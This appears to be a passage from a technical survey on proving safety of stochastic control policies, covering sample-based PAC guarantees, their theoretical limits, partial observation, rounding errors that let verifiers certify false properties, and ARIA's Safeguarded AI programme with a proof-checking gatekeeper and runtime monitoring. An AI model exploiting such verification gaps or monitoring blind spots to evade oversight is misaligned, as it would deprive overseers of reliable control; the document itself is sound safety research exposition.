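| Model | η | B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
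| Grid world | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Cycle, forward steps of probability 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| 100 states, one rare step | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

V remained valid in all seven, although the formula guaranteed this for only four. The formula is conservative because it multiplies every error by the largest value of V in the model, and a single rare step can make that value very large.

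For continuous systems, the set usually contains noise distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) assumes that the true distribution lies within a known distance β of the one in the model. Two distributions are within β of each other if one can be turned into the other without moving any outcome by more than β. In the linear system x′ = 0.5x + w, the policy satisfies the specification as long as the noise stays below 0.5 in size. The model's noise lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the system tolerates any β below 0.4. But a normal distribution is infinitely far from every bounded one by this measure. Samples alone cannot establish β, because a large disturbance may be too rare to appear among them.

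### Proofs from data

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses samples in place of a known noise distribution. The method still requires the system's equations and the exact range of the noise.

Staying safe forever with positive probability requires an absorbing subset, so their method first computes a robust invariant set, which no possible disturbance can push the system out of. This step requires only the equations and the noise range. The method then uses samples to bound the probability of reaching this set safely.

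For the second part, a solver looks for a polynomial h that grows by a factor γ > 1 at each step outside the invariant set, under every sampled disturbance. If h has m coefficients and the number of samples is at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

then with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance breaks the growth condition with probability at most ε, whatever the state. Since h is bounded, it can grow only some number K of times before the system reaches the invariant set. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ.

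In one example, the system's state is a point in a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies the point's distance r from the centre by the absolute value of 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where the noise d ranges from −1 to 1 but has a standard deviation of only 0.07. In the worst case, d = 1, the factor is 0.9 + r². The largest robust invariant set is therefore r² ≤ 0.1, which is a tenth of the disc's area.

With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and the 15 coefficients of a polynomial of degree 4, the formula requires 1,528 samples. On average, the method proved that the system stays in the disc forever with probability at least 0.8 when it starts in 43% of the disc, and with probability at least 0.5 when it starts in 74%. In all nine systems that Wu and colleagues tried, the region with a proved probability of 0.8 was larger than the region that a worst-case proof could cover. In the six-dimensional system, it covered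 19% of the safe set, compared with 6.5% for the worst-case proof.

The 99.9% confidence accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples, but not for later changes in the noise, such as when a dry floor becomes wet. Unknown equations are a harder problem. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), which presents a related method for limited time, leaves them to future work.

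An operator may also want one policy for many warehouses. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) learn an interval MDP for each of several sampled environments. They then bound the risk that the policy misses a given performance level in a new environment from the same distribution.

### What samples alone cannot show

A learning method is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, after a number of samples fixed in advance, its answer is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on the size of the model but not on its unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues rule out this guarantee for every formula that cannot be decided in a fixed number of steps, including F goal and G not-stairs. Any finite sample leaves some error in the estimated probabilities, and the slipping robot shows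 how much a tiny error can matter. Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time.

The obstacle remains even when the policy is fixed. Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the model, nobody can use samples to learn a ranking certificate, or even check a given one, with a PAC guarantee. However many samples are fixed in advance, the one step that makes progress may again be too rare to appear in them.

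The usual remedy is to assume a known lower bound p_min on every non-zero transition probability. Akshay and colleagues then estimate the model to within (p_min/2)ᴰ/(2D), where D is the largest number of steps on any state's shortest path to the target, which is accurate enough for V to remain valid on the real system. For the corridor without its stairs, p_min is 1/3 and D is 3, so the allowed error is about 0.0008, although 0.22 would be small enough. The allowed error shrinks exponentially as D grows, and D is not available to the learner. It is an open question whether a much larger error could be allowed.

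Perez and colleagues instead assume a known recurrence time, the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state of some bottom component twice. By then, the run's long-term behaviour is usually clear. With ε = 0.05, 738 runs of this length are enough to estimate the probability of satisfaction to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The corridor robot's recurrence time is 14 steps. If we knew only that the model has five states and that p_min is 1/3, we would have to use a general bound of about 8,900 steps.

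Proving that a property of a finite chain holds with probability one requires no samples if the possible transitions are known. Estimating probabilities between 0 and 1 still requires samples, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found an error in most earlier methods for doing so.

Those methods compute confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, collect more samples if the result is too imprecise, and repeat. Each interval alone may be right with probability 95%, but the chance that at least one is wrong grows with every repetition. For the usual kinds of interval, an endless series almost surely contains a wrong one. The published proofs ignore this, so they are invalid. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, whose intervals are all correct at once with the stated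 probability. On average, their tool also needed about a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best.

### Memory, cameras and retraining

The proof rules assume that the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. A recurrent network violates this assumption because it carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so it may act differently in the same position. Adding the hidden state to the model restores the assumption but makes the check much harder. With two coordinates and 64 hidden numbers, a grid with only 100 points along each axis would have 10¹³² points. The invariant must also include the hidden state, so a robot that restarts halfway through a job with an empty memory may be in a combination of position and memory that the proof does not cover.

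Partial observation causes a different problem, because a proof that lets the action depend on the true state is about a policy the agent cannot run. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) describes two states that look the same to the agent. In one, the agent has to take action c to continue its task, and in the other, c leads into a trap. An agent that could see the state would satisfy the specification with probability one from either, but no policy does so for an agent that cannot tell the two apart.

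Under partial observation, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy satisfies a Büchi condition with positive probability. But an algorithm can decide whether some policy satisfies it with probability one, as Zhou and colleagues explain, and the answer depends only on which states the agent might be in, not on how likely each one is.

These results concern the search for a policy. If a trained policy has finite memory and the model is finite, the true state and the policy's memory together form an ordinary Markov chain, and a certificate can use the true state even though the policy cannot observe it. But the model must specify the probability of every observation in every state. For a camera, that means a distribution over images for each position that accounts for variations in lighting and dirt on the lens.

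A more limited proof assumes that the error from the camera and its network is bounded, for instance that the estimated position is always within 10 centimetres of the true one. Tests can support this assumption only for conditions similar to those tested. Manganaris and colleagues note that learned robot policies generalise poorly to unfamiliar settings.

Training a policy further or compressing its network to run on a smaller chip changes its outputs, so the new policy needs a new check. The old certificate is a good first candidate, and a grid check may leave a margin that covers small changes. For the vehicle that drives half a metre per step, the proof showed that the certificate falls by 0.01 metres on average, so it also covers every new policy whose moves differ from the old ones by less than 0.01 metres. But someone has to prove that limit at every position.

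### Trusting the check

The network in the robot may not compute exactly the function that the verifier analysed. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. The order can differ between processors. The verifier's own calculations may also contain rounding errors. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 how to find inputs that violate a property a verifier had reported as proved.

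Certificates with very small margins are especially vulnerable to rounding error. The Streett supermartingale 1 − e⁻ˣ for the upward-drifting walk is valid, but at x = 100, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds its value to exactly 1, so a numerical check would detect no decrease.

Model checkers for finite MDPs have similar problems, as well as ordinary bugs. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, therefore have the model checker Storm produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. To prove upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target under a fixed policy, the certificate assigns each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1, which must be 1 on the target and at least the expected value of x at the next state everywhere else.

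A certificate for a lower bound uses the opposite inequality and includes a ranking function, which proves that the target is reachable from every state where x is positive. Without the ranking function, a state that only loops back to itself would pass with x = 1, although it never reaches the target.

The checker uses exact fractions, so it rejects 0.3333333 as an upper bound on a probability of 1/3. Because of such small errors, the standard algorithm with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates. Rounding every result in the safe direction avoided many of them. Using the better of two algorithms, Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 test problems. The checker is itself proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and it usually handles models with up to a million states within 30 seconds.

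Some steps depend on unverified code, including the one that builds the MDP from its description. The certificates also cover only reachability and expected rewards so far. For a temporal specification, someone would still have to check separately that the product and its accepting components are correct.

### A formula that permits too much

An office robot in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues has to visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. With words for its symbols, the printed formula is

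GF office1 and GF office2 and G busy ⇒ not conference and F break.

Captions under the parts of the formula show readers what is intended. But a tool that follows the usual precedence rules applies "and" before "⇒", and G before both. The formula then means that if the robot visits both offices infinitely often and the conference room is always busy, then the robot does not start in the conference room and eventually visits the break room. A robot that stands in the storage room forever satisfies this because it never visits the offices, and a certificate that its policy satisfies the formula would be valid.

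The safety part should be G(busy ⇒ not conference), with brackets around the implication. Testing a formula on a few behaviours with a known answer, such as standing still, catches mistakes of this kind, but it does not reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. For example, a robot can satisfy GF dock even if it waits twice as long before each visit to the dock as before the previous one.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

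The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, has supported some of the research on certificates through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024. The programme is meant to extend the separation of search from checking to much larger systems. A capable AI system would help experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of acceptable outcomes. The AI system would then propose a policy with a proof. A small trusted program, the gatekeeper, would let the policy act only if the proof was correct, so nobody would have to trust the AI system that found it.

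By the end of 2025, the agency appears to have shifted its focus from training new AI systems to mathematical tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. This is reasonable, since general AI systems already write many proofs, but the model of the world is still the weakest part of the plan.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in 2024. A proof concerns symbols, not the physical world, and the most worrying dangers from AI involve people, biology and whole societies, which no existing model describes exactly enough. Even with such a model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A guarantee about a physical machine would also end once somebody altered the machine, so the machine would need constant inspection.

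Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who described the general approach in the same year, propose that a model can allow a wide range of outcomes wherever knowledge is lacking, as an interval MDP does. The policy then has to be safe for all of them. They also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup policy if observations contradict the model. The approach makes most sense for well-understood machinery with clear limits. It makes less sense for an AI system that talks to the public, because such a system is harder to model and nobody can write down its specification.

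Monitoring also detects some errors much more easily than others. If the corridor robot's wheels gripped half the time instead of two thirds, about a hundred steps would usually be enough to detect the difference. The one-in-a-million slip would go undetected until it made the robot fall.
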